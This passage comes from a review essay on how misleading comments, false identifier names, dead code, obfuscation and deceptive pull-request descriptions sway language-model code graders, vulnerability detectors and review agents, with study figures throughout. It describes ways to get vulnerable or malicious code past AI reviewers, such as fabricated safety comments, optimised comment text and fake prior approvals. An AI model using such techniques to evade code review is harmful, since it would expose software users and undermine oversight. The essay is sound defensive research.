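All 100 programs were vulnerable, so the experiment did not measure false alarms, and a model that reported every flaw it could name would do well regardless of the comments. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) suggests this is a realistic concern. The researchers gave six models 247 vulnerable files and 250 files in which developers had fixed the flaw. Under a neutral prompt, GPT-4o-mini flagged 97% of the vulnerable files but cleared only 3% of the fixed ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku cleared the most fixed files, at 32%. Some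 of the fixed files may have had other flaws. But when the researchers read the models' reasons for flagging the vulnerable files, five of the six models had mostly cited something other than the known flaw. Thornton's keywords reduce this problem somewhat, since a response counts only if it mentions the right kind of flaw.

The programs were also simpler than most real code. Each was 15 to 60 lines long and had a single flaw. Thornton does not claim that the results extend to large production systems.

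Finally, Thornton wrote the comments in advance and did not adapt them to any model, so other comments may work better. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) contrasts Thornton's result with a study called ALIBI, in which comments with fabricated safety claims got vulnerable code past language model detectors. The effect is much larger in the worst case. *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* (Sun, Oprea and Wong, 2026) reports that inert text chosen by optimisation and placed in comments flipped 91.5% of correct detections, compared with 13.2% for random text.

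### The misses behind the average

The 14 detections that the commercial models lost came from 11 programs. Three of the models missed the same Java program, whose authorisation check spans several steps. If the misses had fallen on programs at random, three would have landed on the same program only about 2% of the time. But the models would miss borderline programs more often than others even without the comments.

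When instructed to treat all comments as untrusted, the models lost 4 detections instead of 14. This suggests that the comments caused some of the misses, though the instruction may have made the models more careful in general.

### Models that grade code

Developers also use language models to judge whether code does what someone asked for. In this role, models have responded to comments much more strongly.

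In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) took 200 beginner-level contest problems in each of five programming languages. For each problem they chose one correct and one incorrect solution written by people, 2,000 in all, and removed the original comments. They then tested six kinds of change, one at a time. Four added a comment: a declaration that the code was correct, a claim that an expert had written it, a claim that a beginner had written it, or a false description of the task. Another gave the variables random names, and the last added a function that nothing called. Six models read each problem and solution, reasoned step by step, and answered "correct" or "incorrect".

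The declaration of correctness made all six models more likely to accept code as correct. The table shows the share of Python solutions each model accepted before and after the researchers added the declaration.

| Judge | Correct solutions accepted | Incorrect solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.7% → 92.2% | 36.9% → 49.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79.7% → 88.1% | 36.5% → 48.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.2% → 82.8% | 19.3% → 34.7% |
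| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.0% → 83.3% | 16.5% → 41.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.2% → 53.7% | 7.3% → 14.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.0% → 46.4% | 5.3% → 28.2% |

The researchers added the comment to both correct and incorrect solutions, so it gave no information about which were correct. Overall accuracy still rose for the last four models in the table. These models had been too strict, rejecting more than a third of the correct solutions, and the comment made them more lenient. Reporting only accuracy would have made the comment look helpful.

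False descriptions of the task instead made the judges stricter. GPT-4o's acceptance of correct Java solutions fell from 86.5% to 59.8%. In one case the researchers examined, the judge used the false description in its reasoning to justify rejecting correct code. Claims that a beginner had written the code also made the judges stricter in 95% of comparisons, by 5.6 points on average. Claims of expert authorship had little effect.

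Replacing variable names with strings of 24 random letters made judges more lenient in 80% of comparisons. Moon and colleagues then varied the length of the names, using Gemini 2.0 Flash on the Python solutions. One-letter names made the model stricter than the original names did. Names of two or more letters made it more lenient, increasingly so up to 48 letters. The researchers suggest that the model may take long names as a sign of sophistication. Another possibility is that meaningless names make mistakes harder to find, so the judge misses them and accepts the code. In the one example the researchers give, random names led the model into faulty reasoning, whereas with the declaration of correctness its reasoning was sound but it still reached the wrong verdict.

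Adding eight unused functions had a similar effect, raising the share of incorrect Python solutions that Gemini accepted from 36.5% to 53.4%. Adding only one had no consistent effect across the judges. The eight functions also made the code much longer, so the increase may be due to the added length.

### Notes beside the code

A judge may also see text that accompanies the code but is not part of it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) studied judges that choose the better of two answers, using 5,352 pairs in which one answer was known to be right. They tested 12 cues. One was the order of the answers, and the other 11 were short notes in the prompt about matters such as tone, length or origin. Nearly all the notes described the first answer favourably or the second less favourably.

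Results for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small model specialised in code, show why the order of the answers matters. On code-writing tasks without notes, it chose correctly 61.0% of the time when the right answer came first and 44.3% when it came second. Adding a note that praised the first answer's confident tone changed these figures to 92.6% and 8.4%, because the model now chose the first answer almost every time. Averaged over both orders, its accuracy was close to chance with or without the note.

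The note also made the model look more reliable. When shown the same pair twice, it made the same choice 58.6% of the time without the note and 86.1% of the time with it. Consistency across reruns therefore doesn't prove that a judge is evaluating the code, since a model that always follows an irrelevant cue is also consistent.

The GPT model was a much better judge, with 77% to 83% accuracy on the three tasks. One of the notes lowered its accuracy at choosing between unit tests from 77.5% to 61.0%. But Zhao and colleagues tested this model only with the right answer first, so a note that raised its accuracy may just have made the model favour the first answer. The results for the third judge, Qwen3-4B, are also incomplete, because it gave a usable verdict in only 44% of cases.

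### When the submitter writes the explanation

Software developers usually propose changes through pull requests, which combine new code with a written description. Someone who wants to slip in a vulnerability controls both. In *SEVRA-BENCH*, Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) tested this situation using 150 real security fixes. They reversed each fix to bring the flaw back, and paired the reversed change with 15 kinds of misleading description. Eight AI review agents could read the project's files and search its code before approving or rejecting the request. Their instructions did not mention security.

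Agents built on Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5 rejected most requests under every kind of description. The rejection rates of the other five varied far more with the description. Some of them rejected fewer than 35% of requests when the change was described as already approved or as required by other software. When the same kind of change was described as a security improvement, even the weaker agents rejected more than half.

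Melo and colleagues attribute the pattern to whether an agent can check the claim. If a description mentions new tests and the change contains none, the agent can see the contradiction, but it cannot check an earlier approval that exists only in the description. The effects also varied by model. When there was an appeal to urgency, Grok Code Fast rejected only 10% of requests, while DeepSeek V4-Flash rejected 80%.

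The study's design makes the percentages harder to interpret. Of the 2,250 original requests, the researchers kept the 1,062 that at least one of two cheaper agents had approved. This makes the rejection rates lower than they would be on the full set, especially for those two agents, which were among the eight tested. There were no harmless requests, so an agent that rejected everything would have scored 100%. There was also no version with an honest description, so we can't tell how often the agents miss the flaw without deception.

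Of the changes that GLM-5 approved when the description claimed an earlier approval, it rejected over 80% under other descriptions. This figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because an agent that rejected 80% of all requests at random, without reading the descriptions, would produce about the same result. The differences between descriptions for a single agent are better evidence that wording matters.

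### Why finding a flaw and grading code might differ

Thornton suggests that security review resists manipulation because the answer can be verified, since the code either contains the flaw or doesn't. On this account, a comment can steer a model that is writing code or giving an opinion, but can't easily override a pattern the model recognises. Thornton contrasts the result with CodeCrash, where misleading text lowered performance at reasoning about code by an average of 23.2%.

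Verifiability can't be the whole explanation. Whether a contest solution is correct is just as objective, yet Moon and colleagues' judges were still swayed. Verdicts on vulnerability can also change greatly. In Alexopoulos and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o-mini went from flagging nearly every file to flagging almost none when the prompt firmly asserted that a particular kind of flaw was absent. Its detection rate fell from 97.2% to 3.6%, and the share of fixed files it cleared rose from 3.2% to 98.0%.

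This points to a second explanation, that such text mainly changes how readily a model gives a certain answer. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, tested this on eight models. They kept the code fixed and varied the supposed author, the wording of the task and the result of an earlier scan. Detections and false alarms rose and fell together by nearly equal amounts, while precision, the share of flagged code that was really vulnerable, stayed almost flat. The context changed how often models flagged code, but not how well they recognised vulnerable code. The acceptance rates in Moon and colleagues' study follow much the same pattern.

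If that is right, the form of the question may matter more than its subject. Moon and colleagues' judges had to give a single verdict, which a small change in their readiness to accept code can reverse. Thornton's models had to identify vulnerabilities, and they may still report an obvious flaw even if they have become slightly more inclined to accept the code. None of these studies tested this by giving the same models the same code and comments and changing only the question.

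More direct tests of difficulty suggest that models rely more on other information when the code gives them weak evidence. Shahriar and colleagues found that flaws that take reasoning about the code's meaning to detect were generally 1.3 to 2 times as susceptible to context as flaws with a recognisable surface pattern. In Zhao and colleagues' study, a note about length lowered the GPT model's accuracy on code-writing tasks by 8 points for easy pairs and 14 for hard ones. This pattern would fit Thornton's null result for the commercial models, which found most of the flaws easily. It fits the open models less well, because they missed 28% to 47% of the flaws in bare code and still showed no clear effect, though their intervals are wide.

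Whether the model can check a claim also seems to matter, judging by the pull requests, but this doesn't explain Thornton's result either. Many of the deceptive comments in that experiment referred to reviews or safeguards that the model could not look up, and they had little effect on average. The position of the claims may have mattered. Thornton's were inside the code, while those in several of the other studies were in the prompt or a separate description, where a model may treat them as more authoritative. But Moon and colleagues' comments were also inside the code, and they changed many verdicts.

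Thornton's commercial models were also newer than Moon and colleagues' judges, and newer or stronger models have often been steadier. For example, the prompt that nearly eliminated GPT-4o-mini's detections lowered Claude Opus 4.5's detection rate by only 7 points. But Moon and colleagues found no general advantage for larger models. False descriptions of the task changed GPT-4o's accuracy by 20.8 points on average and GPT-4o-mini's by 16.1. Testing Moon and colleagues' comments on Thornton's models would help separate the effect of the model from that of the task.

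## Experiments that rename identifiers or add dead code

A tester can delete a program's comments but has to replace its variable names, and the choice of replacements determines what the experiment measures. If `sql` in the function `find` becomes `v1`, the model loses a useful clue. If it becomes `safe_query`, the model gets a false clue. If it becomes a string of 32 random letters, the model loses the clue and the code also becomes longer and unlike what developers write. Papers often report the effects of lost clues, false clues and unfamiliar code as a single drop in performance.

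The models in the experiments below read the code and answered without running it.

### From similar names to false ones

Shen and colleagues built Face/Off to change names in steps, first to similar names, then to placeholders such as `func0` and `var0`, and finally to names from an unrelated program. They keep the names of library functions, so even the placeholder version leaves the model some descriptive words.

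In one task, models judged whether a short description matched a piece of code. Half of the descriptions were correct and half came at random from other programs, so guessing would score 50%.

| Model | Original names | Similar names | Placeholders | False names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 94.0% | 91.8% | 87.6% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 90.5% | 86.6% | 85.3% | 73.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.3% | 84.7% | 79.7% | 67.9% |

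Most of the lost accuracy came from rejecting correct descriptions. GPT-4o-mini accepted 76.5% of them when the code had its original names and 39.2% when it had false ones. GPT-3.5 also did worse with placeholder names and worst with false names.

False names hurt code search even more, where a model ranks programs by how well they fit a description. The score is the average of 1/rank as a percentage, so it is 100 if the right program always comes first and 50 if it always comes second. GraphCodeBERT's score fell from 94.0 to 79.8 with placeholders and to 45.8 with false names.

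The difference between removing informative names and replacing them with false ones is clearer in code completion. Each model saw the start of a function, without a description of the task, and had to write the rest. Placeholder names changed the four models' success rates by between −4 and +3 percentage points, while false names lowered them by 11 to 29 points. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 succeeded 86.2% of the time with the original names, 89.4% with placeholders and 57.5% with false names. Some of this reliance on names is reasonable, because the first lines of a function don't fully determine the rest.

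Eight models also wrote one-sentence summaries of code, and all scored lower after every kind of renaming. However, the score counts words shared with a human-written summary, so it is a poor measure of whether a model understood the program. When Shen and colleagues shuffled every token in the code, GPT-3.5's score fell from 18.8 to 15.0, about as much as when they replaced names with placeholders.

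All of these models are several generations old, with the newest dating from 2024, so the results show that renaming can have large effects but not how large they are for current models. The gap between original and false names persisted, though, through the prompts and retraining that Shen and colleagues tried.

### Whether answers follow the false names

A lower score doesn't prove that the model followed the false names, since any strange name might confuse it. Shen and colleagues therefore gave each model some code and had it choose between two descriptions, the correct one and the one for the program the false names came from. Every wrong answer in this test fits the names rather than the code.

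With placeholders, three of the four models chose the correct description at least 98.6% of the time, almost exactly as often as with the original names. With false names, those three chose the wrong description 21% to 27% of the time, and GPT-3.5 did so 48% of the time. Removing the original names did not measurably hurt the three stronger models on this task, so their errors came from the false names.

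In one example, the original function computes how far numbers lie from their average. When its names were replaced with those from a function about even and odd numbers, GPT-3.5 completed it with code to count even and odd numbers, even though the preceding line had computed an average.

Renaming variables had almost no effect in a task where the rest of the code determined the answer. Shen and colleagues selected 317 variables whose type, such as text or whole number, can be inferred from the surrounding lines, and asked three models to identify each type. Renaming changed accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points compared with the original names, and none of the changes was statistically significant. GPT-4o-mini was even more accurate with misleading names (84.9%) than with placeholders (79.5%).

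This suggests that names matter less when a model can easily read the answer from the code. But the effect may be smaller partly because the test changed only one variable name per question, while the main experiments changed every eligible name, including the function's. Function names seem to matter most. In a separate test that replaced one name at a time, summary scores averaged 16.8 after a change to the function's name and 19.0 after a change to a local variable's name.

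### People and models on the same code

People also use names as a shortcut, so a model that does worse when names are bad may only be doing what a programmer would do. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (Le, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) compared seven models with 50 computer science undergraduates on the same task, predicting the output of 20 short Python and JavaScript functions for a given input. The undergraduate data came from an earlier experiment.

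Each function came in five versions. Besides changing names, the researchers used control-flow flattening, which cuts a function into pieces and puts them in a loop, where a counter or lookup table determines which piece runs next. The program behaves as before, but its steps no longer appear in a natural order. The table shows the share of correct predictions for the students, the two most accurate models and a third model for comparison.

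| | Original | Meaningless names | False names | Flattened | Flattened, meaningless names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 40% | 39% | 38% | 34% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64% | 64% | 52% | 57% | 56% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45% | 44% | 34% | 38% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16% | 23% | 12% | 17% | 20% |

Flattening lowered accuracy by 6 to 7 points for the students and the two best models. Meaningless names made little difference to any of them. False names lowered the two models' accuracy by 11 to 12 points but the students' by only about 2. The drop also depended on the programming language, with the DeepSeek model losing 20 points in JavaScript and 5 in Python.

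The comparison with people is less certain than it looks in the table. The students' percentages are consistent with about 120 answers per version, so few that even their largest fall, from 40% to 31%, could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.12). The most experienced students appeared to do better with false names, rising from 40% to 56%, which Le and colleagues take as a sign that experts rely on the code's structure. But the 56% seems to be 15 correct answers out of 27, so this rise could also be due to chance.

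Four of the models were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. They tended to fail on the same items as the students, with correlations between 0.30 and 0.47, compared with 0.02 to 0.10 for the other three models. The reasoning model with the highest correlation was a small Phi-4 model, but it never got more than 6% of its predictions right on any version. Two of the reasoning models were accurate, but their accuracy collapsed when a prompt limited them to short answers.

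False names did not generally make the models more confident in their mistakes. On a second set of 50 problems, confidence in wrong answers was higher with false names than with meaningless ones for 24 problems and lower for 26. The models in the study have at most 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), far fewer than the leading commercial models.

### Wrong names in reconstructed code

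A much stronger model can work out what code does and still repeat the false names in it. In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) gave wrong names to parts of two JavaScript programs, a physics simulation and a route finder. An obfuscator, a tool that makes code hard to read, then encoded the names and rearranged the control flow. Claude Opus 4.6 had to turn the result back into readable code.

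The wrong names reappeared in all 13 baseline runs, eight on the simulation and five on the route finder. For example, the simulation's setting for how strongly objects repel each other came back as `attraction`. In 15 of 17 runs on the simulation, the model kept a wrong name in the code even though its comments or explanation described the operation correctly. It kept names unrelated to the subject just as often, so plausibility alone doesn't explain the errors. The model corrected wrong names in readable versions of the code, though those were single exploratory runs.

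The model kept the wrong names in all 12 runs in this part of the study, even when told to check each name against the mathematics or warned that the names might be deliberately misleading. Three of the 12 runs had no such instructions. Asking for a fresh implementation worked much better, with `attraction` appearing in only one of five runs and none of the wrong names appearing in the route finder.

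Whether keeping the false names counts as an error depends on the aim. Someone who asks for the original source may want the original names, even wrong ones, as Guzmán Lorenzo acknowledges. In a security review, though, the reconstruction is only a first step, and the next reader gets the false names in code that now looks clean. When a fresh copy of the model checked the reconstructed code, it identified wrong names in two of three runs but never removed them all.

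The study covers two programs and mostly one model. Its author designed the tests and, knowing which names were wrong, also judged whether the model's descriptions were correct. Still, a wrong name in a model's output clearly does not prove that the model misunderstood the code.

### Why dead code can be hard to recognise

Dead code can also supply a false clue, as in version D of `find`, which contains a correct query that never runs. The `if False` there makes it obvious that the branch is dead, but other conditions are harder to recognise as always false. For example, `n * (n + 1) % 2 == 1` is false for every whole number n, because either n or n + 1 is even, so their product is even. To see that the branch is dead, a reader has to know this and also that n is always a whole number, which may depend on code in another file. A condition that always has the same value, but not obviously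 so, is called an opaque predicate.

No algorithm can recognise all dead code. A line that follows a long computation may run only if the computation finishes, and no algorithm can determine in every case whether a computation will finish (the halting problem). Code whose result is never used is also difficult to classify, because a function call is dead only if the function has no other effect, such as writing to a file.

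A model that mistakes dead code for live code may miss a flaw if the dead code is a safety check, and will raise a false alarm if the dead code contains the flaw. The model doesn't always have to determine whether code runs, though. To flag `find`, it only needs to detect that some input can reach the unsafe query.

Simple dead code had little effect on most of the models in Face/Off. Shen and colleagues inserted a short dead block into code that kept its original names and repeated the description task. Three models lost less than one point, while GPT-3.5 fell from 78.3% to 64.0%.

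More recent models can also handle neutral names and unreachable branches. Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, asked seven models to translate short programs into Python, then ran the translations to see if they worked. The models received each program in its original form and in five obfuscated versions, two with neutral names and one with dead branches. GPT-4.1's success rate fell only from 92.9% on the originals to an average of 90.0% on the obfuscated versions, and Qwen3-Coder-30B's rose from 88.3% to 90.5%. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an older and smaller model, dropped from 71.8% to 59.6%.

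So removing names and using unfamiliar code does not necessarily hurt a strong model much. However, the renaming in this experiment did not introduce misleading names, and the programs were versions of HumanEval, a widely used set of 164 short problems that the models may have seen in training.

### Verdicts on vulnerable code

Translating a program correctly requires following all of it, whereas a security verdict may depend on one missing check. *A Systematic Study of Code Obfuscation Against LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 565 vulnerable files in C, C++, Python and Solidity, a language for blockchain programs. A model got credit only if it named the right type of flaw.

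The table shows detection rates for some of the models and five of the 12 kinds of edit. In the last two columns, the edit moved part of the program into a second programming language, or replaced the code with instructions for a small interpreter included in the file (virtualisation).

| Model and language | Original | Neutral names | No comments | Opaque predicates | Second language | Virtualisation |
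|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, C | 29% | 24% | 35% | 26% | 16% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, C++ | 24% | 18% | 20% | 17% | 7% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Solidity | 78% | 75% | 79% | 76% | 80% | 74% |
| GPT-4o, C | 16% | 7% | 11% | 11% | 6% | 3% |
| GPT-4o, Python | 27% | 20% | 25% | 23% | 11% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3, Python | 24% | 28% | 29% | 21% | 19% | 19% |
| o3-mini, Python | 14% | 20% | 15% | 15% | 12% | 16% |

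Virtualisation and the use of a second language lowered detection the most, especially in C and C++. Neutral names lowered detection for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 but raised it for the other two models on Python. Removing comments also raised detection in some cases and lowered it in others. Across all models and edits, an edit made a model miss something it had previously detected in 7.5% to 10.7% of cases, depending on the language, and detect something it had previously missed in 6.4% to 8.1%.

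GPT-4o wrote the edited versions. Hort and colleagues found that published edits often fail to preserve behaviour, and a language model rewriting a long file for a new interpreter has many chances to remove the flaw by accident. Some of the largest drops may therefore reflect correct verdicts on code that was no longer vulnerable.

Li and colleagues suggest that some edits improve detection by removing misleading surface clues and directing the model's attention to the flaw. But they scored only vulnerable files, as Thornton did, so a model would also seem to improve if it just listed more possible flaws in strange-looking code. Under a looser rule that counted any reported flaw, Qwen2.5-14B's rate on the C files rose from 39% to 80% after renaming, which could mean that it detected flaws better or just reported more of them.

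The study also doesn't settle which models are most robust. Li and colleagues report in one place that models with more than 8 billion parameters are steadier, and in another that larger models and reasoning models lose more detections. Counting losses makes capable models look fragile, because a model can only lose detections it had made.

Böke and Torka (2025), in *Digital Camouflage*, did include a little safe code. They took 20 vulnerable and 20 safe C functions and obfuscated them inside the LLVM compiler. LLVM translates C into a lower-level language before turning it into machine instructions, and the obfuscator rearranged the program in that lower-level language. The table shows how three models judged the functions before and after obfuscation.

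| Model | Vulnerable functions flagged, of 20 | Safe functions cleared, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 17 → 16 | 15 → 5 |
| Gemini Flash 2.5 | 15 → 16 | 12 → 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 → 18 | 12 → 6 |

After obfuscation, the models flagged about as many vulnerable functions as before, or more, but they also flagged far more safe ones. The main change was therefore a rise in false alarms, although Böke and Torka conclude at one point that obfuscation makes models miss flaws. The prompt may have contributed to the false alarms, because it described the altered code as obfuscated and asked about signs of malicious behaviour as well as vulnerabilities.

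They also write that changes at the compiler level consistently cause these models to make errors, while simple changes to the source code often don't. The second claim would fit the small effects of neutral names on strong models, but they give figures only for the compiler-level changes.

### Obfuscated malicious packages

The same problem arises in malware screening, where authors have a reason to hide what their code does. In *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection*, Guo, Song and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on packages from PyPI, the main public collection of Python software. For one test they obfuscated 1,041 malicious and 1,019 harmless packages with a tool that gives variables long random names, rearranges control flow and encodes strings.

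Obfuscation caused opposite errors in two models that judged the packages without further help. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from about 97% on ordinary packages to 53% on obfuscated ones, where it missed about 85% of the malicious packages. GPT-4o instead flagged 62% of the harmless obfuscated packages as malicious.

The researchers' own system, IntelGuard, held up much better, with accuracy falling from 99.0% to 96.5%. It first extracts the code that leads up to sensitive operations, such as network access or running a command, and describes in words what that code does. It then finds similar cases in a collection built from security companies' reports and gives them to a language model along with the code. Changing the names in the code has little effect on such a description. In one example, the descriptions of two versions had a similarity of 0.93, compared with 0.42 for the code.

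Guo and colleagues attribute the difference between IntelGuard and the unaided models to the retrieved expert knowledge. However, IntelGuard used GPT-4.1-mini, which is newer than the two unaided models, so part of its advantage may come from the model. SocketAI, an existing scanner, is a fairer comparison because it also used GPT-4.1-mini, along with a smaller model from the same family. It caught 87% of malicious packages with or without obfuscation, but obfuscation raised the share of harmless packages it flagged from about 6% to 19%. For IntelGuard, that share rose from 0.5% to about 4%.

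None of these figures isolates the effect of names. Random names remove clues and also make the code longer and stranger, and encoding strings can hide direct evidence such as web addresses. The test also used obfuscation on both harmless and malicious packages, so its presence did not help tell them apart. In practice, obfuscation may be a warning sign, though honest developers also use it, for example to protect trade secrets.

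## Agents that can search and run the code

Unlike a model reading a single file, an agent can look up the function behind a reassuring name, search for every place that calls it, and write and run a test. If inert text misleads models only because they have no way to check it, tools should solve most of the problem.

How much edits to the code affect agents seems to depend on the task. Renaming and added comments barely affected agents that solved small security puzzles, and rewriting parts of a repository lowered the scores of bug-repairing agents by a few percentage points. Agents that searched large projects for an unknown flaw did much worse after such edits, but they were instructed not to run the program.

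### Searching for an unknown flaw

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 1,507 real flaws from 188 open-source projects. The flaws are mostly memory errors in C and C++ programs, such as writing past the end of the space set aside for some data. An agent succeeds only if it produces an input that crashes the flawed version but not the version with the developers' fix.

CyberGym has four levels of difficulty. At level 0 the agent gets only the code, and higher levels add a description of the flaw, then a record of where the program crashes, and finally the fix. The best agent in the original paper solved 22% of the tasks at level 1. A successor, *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026), covers 920 flaws and also requires agents to write the fix.

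Zhu and colleagues used level 0 and tested nine pairings of a model with a harness, the software that gives the model tools and runs its commands. The models included GPT-6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5.2. Each agent could spend $2 or take 100 steps per task.

The agents saw each program in its original form and with two kinds of edits. The six standard edits came from earlier robustness tests and included removing comments, reformatting, renaming, inserting dead code, and changing the form of conditions and loops. The researchers derived the other 21, the "natural" edits, from the most common kinds of change in 2,047 real commits (recorded changes to a project). Averaged over the nine pairings, the success rate was 32.8% on the original code, 26.9% after the standard edits and 19.1% after the natural ones.

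The table shows the results for GPT-5.6 Sol with the Codex harness, the most successful pairing.

| Version of the code | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Original | 63.3% |
| Comments removed | 53.3% |
| Dead code inserted | 46.7% |
| Identifiers renamed | 30.0% |
| All three of these edits | 33.3% |
| Natural edits, average of 21 | 36.8% |

Most of these rates are multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests ten tasks with three runs each. If so, the agent succeeded in 19 of 30 runs on the original code, 16 without comments, 14 with dead code and 9 after renaming. A rough test that treats the runs as independent gives p ≈ 0.02 for renaming, 0.3 for adding dead code and 0.6 for removing comments. So renaming probably hurt this agent, but the other two drops could easily be due to chance.

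False names may explain part of the renaming effect. A language model made the edits, which Zhu and colleagues compared with edits made by fixed rules. Both kinds of edit did similar harm except in renaming, where the model tended to choose names that fit the context and were more misleading.

The overall drops are statistically significant (p = 0.004), but the test treats the nine pairings as the sample, and all nine worked on the same few tasks. It therefore shows that the edits hurt a range of agents on these tasks, but the result may not hold for other tasks.

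The tasks were ones GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex had already solved, which could also exaggerate the drop. The 63.3% baseline comes from fresh runs, so it corrects for tasks the agent had solved by chance. But if equivalent versions of a program differ in difficulty, this selection favors tasks whose original version happened to be easy, and those will tend to look harder after any edit. Zhu and colleagues therefore drew eight more tasks at random, whether or not the agent had solved them. GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex still fell from 66.7% to 36.6% under the natural edits, so the selection probably doesn't explain most of the drop.

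### Wrong answers that a test run would expose

The agents had instructions to "read and reason about the source only". They could search the files and write scripts to build an input, but they could not compile or run the project.

Zhu and colleagues examined 109 failed runs by GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex on code with natural edits. In 80% of them, the agent stopped on its own and submitted an input that triggered nothing, while in the other 20% it ran out of budget. Failed runs were shorter than successful ones, averaging about 7,100 tokens of output compared with 8,700.

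An agent that could run the program would see immediately that its input had no effect. CyberGym normally lets an agent submit an input, read the program's response and try again. Zhu and colleagues found that searching and reasoning over many steps did not fix the problem, but they did not test how much feedback from running the code would help.

Doubling the budget from $2 to $4 raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from about 30% to about 42% on code with six of the most harmful natural edits. This closed more than a third of the gap to its success rate on the original code. Larger budgets brought no further improvement.

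With the budget fixed at $2, high reasoning effort raised success on the original code from 20% to 63.3%, but no setting got above 33.2% on the edited code. Since reasoning uses up the budget, this test may understate what reasoning could achieve with a larger budget.

### Restructured code is different from inert text

Most of the natural edits change code that runs. They might move repeated lines into a shared function, replace a chain of conditions with a lookup table, or check a value that a function returns. The program as a whole still behaves the same, but even a reader who ignored every name and comment would have to trace the changed code again. An agent's failure after such an edit therefore doesn't show that it trusted something it should have ignored.

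Zhu and colleagues give an example from Mongoose, a networking library. Two successive versions contain the same flaw, but in the second, the developers moved the lines that copy and send data into a separate function, which put two related calls in different files. The agent found the flaw in the first version, but in the second it failed to connect the two calls, followed a false lead and used up its budget.

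One success and one failure are weak evidence that the change caused the difference, because two runs of an agent that succeeds 63.3% of the time could disagree in up to 46% of cases even on identical code. The example is more useful for illustrating how restructuring could make a flaw harder to find.

Each set of edits includes some that change inert text and some that restructure code, so the drop from 26.9% to 19.1% does not cleanly compare the two kinds. Two of the six standard edits rewrite live conditions or loops. One of the natural edits only deletes dead code, yet it lowered the mean success rate to about 20%, almost as much as the average natural edit.

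Complexity does not easily explain that result, since deleting dead code should make a program easier to read. Zhu and colleagues also reversed four natural edits, for example by copying shared functions back into the places that call them, and found that the edits did similar harm in either direction. The agents may have partly remembered the original code, which is public, and so done worse with any changed version.

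Another test does separate the standard edits from the natural ones. GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex first spent up to $8 rewriting the edited code to make flaws easier to find, then searched the result. When the researchers told it which edit they had made, its success rate rose by 25.9 points on code with standard edits but only 3.5 points on code with natural ones. The six standard edits had lowered this agent's success rate by only 18 points on average, so the 25.9-point gain must come mainly from the edits that had lowered it most.

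An agent can replace a meaningless name with a sensible one once it has worked out what the variable holds. A shared function looks like ordinary good practice, so an agent has no obvious reason to undo it. Zhu and colleagues hope owners could use such edits to slow down attackers' agents, but the edits would presumably hinder an honest reviewer's agent too.

The researchers tested the edited programs, but tests can't prove equivalence, so they also inspected 63 edits to three projects by hand and found 58 equivalent. The other five changed how the program handles a missing value, in one case by replacing a crash with a default. The original flaw was still present after those five edits, but they don't meet the definition of equivalence used here.

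### Repairing bugs in rewritten repositories

Mahmud and colleagues studied agents that repair bugs and could run code as they worked. Each task consisted of a Python repository, a description of the issue, and tests that the repaired code had to pass.

Any one edited version might be unusually easy or hard, so Mahmud and colleagues define a variant distribution, a probability distribution over equivalent versions of the same repository. A short program called a generator specifies this distribution. Each time it runs, the generator randomly chooses which edits to make, in which files and in how many places, and produces a new version.

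Let D(g) be the distribution that generator g produces for a task, and let p(C) be the probability that the agent fixes the bug in version C. The agent's average success and its loss compared with the original version C₀ are

μ(g) = E[p(C)], with C drawn from D(g),

Δ(g) = p(C₀) − μ(g).

An agent is robust to the variation that a generator g describes if Δ(g) is close to zero. A tester who uses this definition has to state the kind of variation, because one generator might make only changes that developers routinely make, while another might put misleading code next to the bug.

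For each version, the generator in the experiment picked three of 14 kinds of edit at random. It always edited the files that the correct fix would change and a random share of the others, making each kind of edit at 70% of the eligible places. Some edits restructured live code, and others added inert text, including unused strings and methods that contain words from the issue description. An agent searching for those words would therefore also find dead code.

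The researchers ran each agent 20 times on the original repository and once on each of 20 edited versions. Running it only once per version may seem too few, but it is the most efficient choice. With R runs in total and K runs per version, the variance of the estimated average is

(Kσ² + ν) / R,

where σ² measures how much the chance of success differs between versions and ν is the average randomness between runs on the same version. For a fixed R, this is smallest when K = 1.

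The study tested four models in two harnesses on 54 tasks from two collections of real bugs, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. This gives 16 combinations of model, harness and collection. The success rate fell in 13 of them, by up to 6.7 points. Six of the drops were statistically significant, while chance alone would produce fewer than one.

No model was reliably the most robust. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen 3.6-27B lost 0.2 points with one harness and 5.2 with the other. Losses were also uneven across tasks, and three tasks accounted for about two-thirds of the largest drop, Claude Opus 4.5's. Because the researchers selected tasks that Opus could solve, the choice of versions may have somewhat inflated its losses, as in Zhu and colleagues' study.

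Successful repairs often became more expensive. On SWE-bench Verified, their average cost rose in all eight combinations, by up to 23%, partly because the agents read more text at each step.

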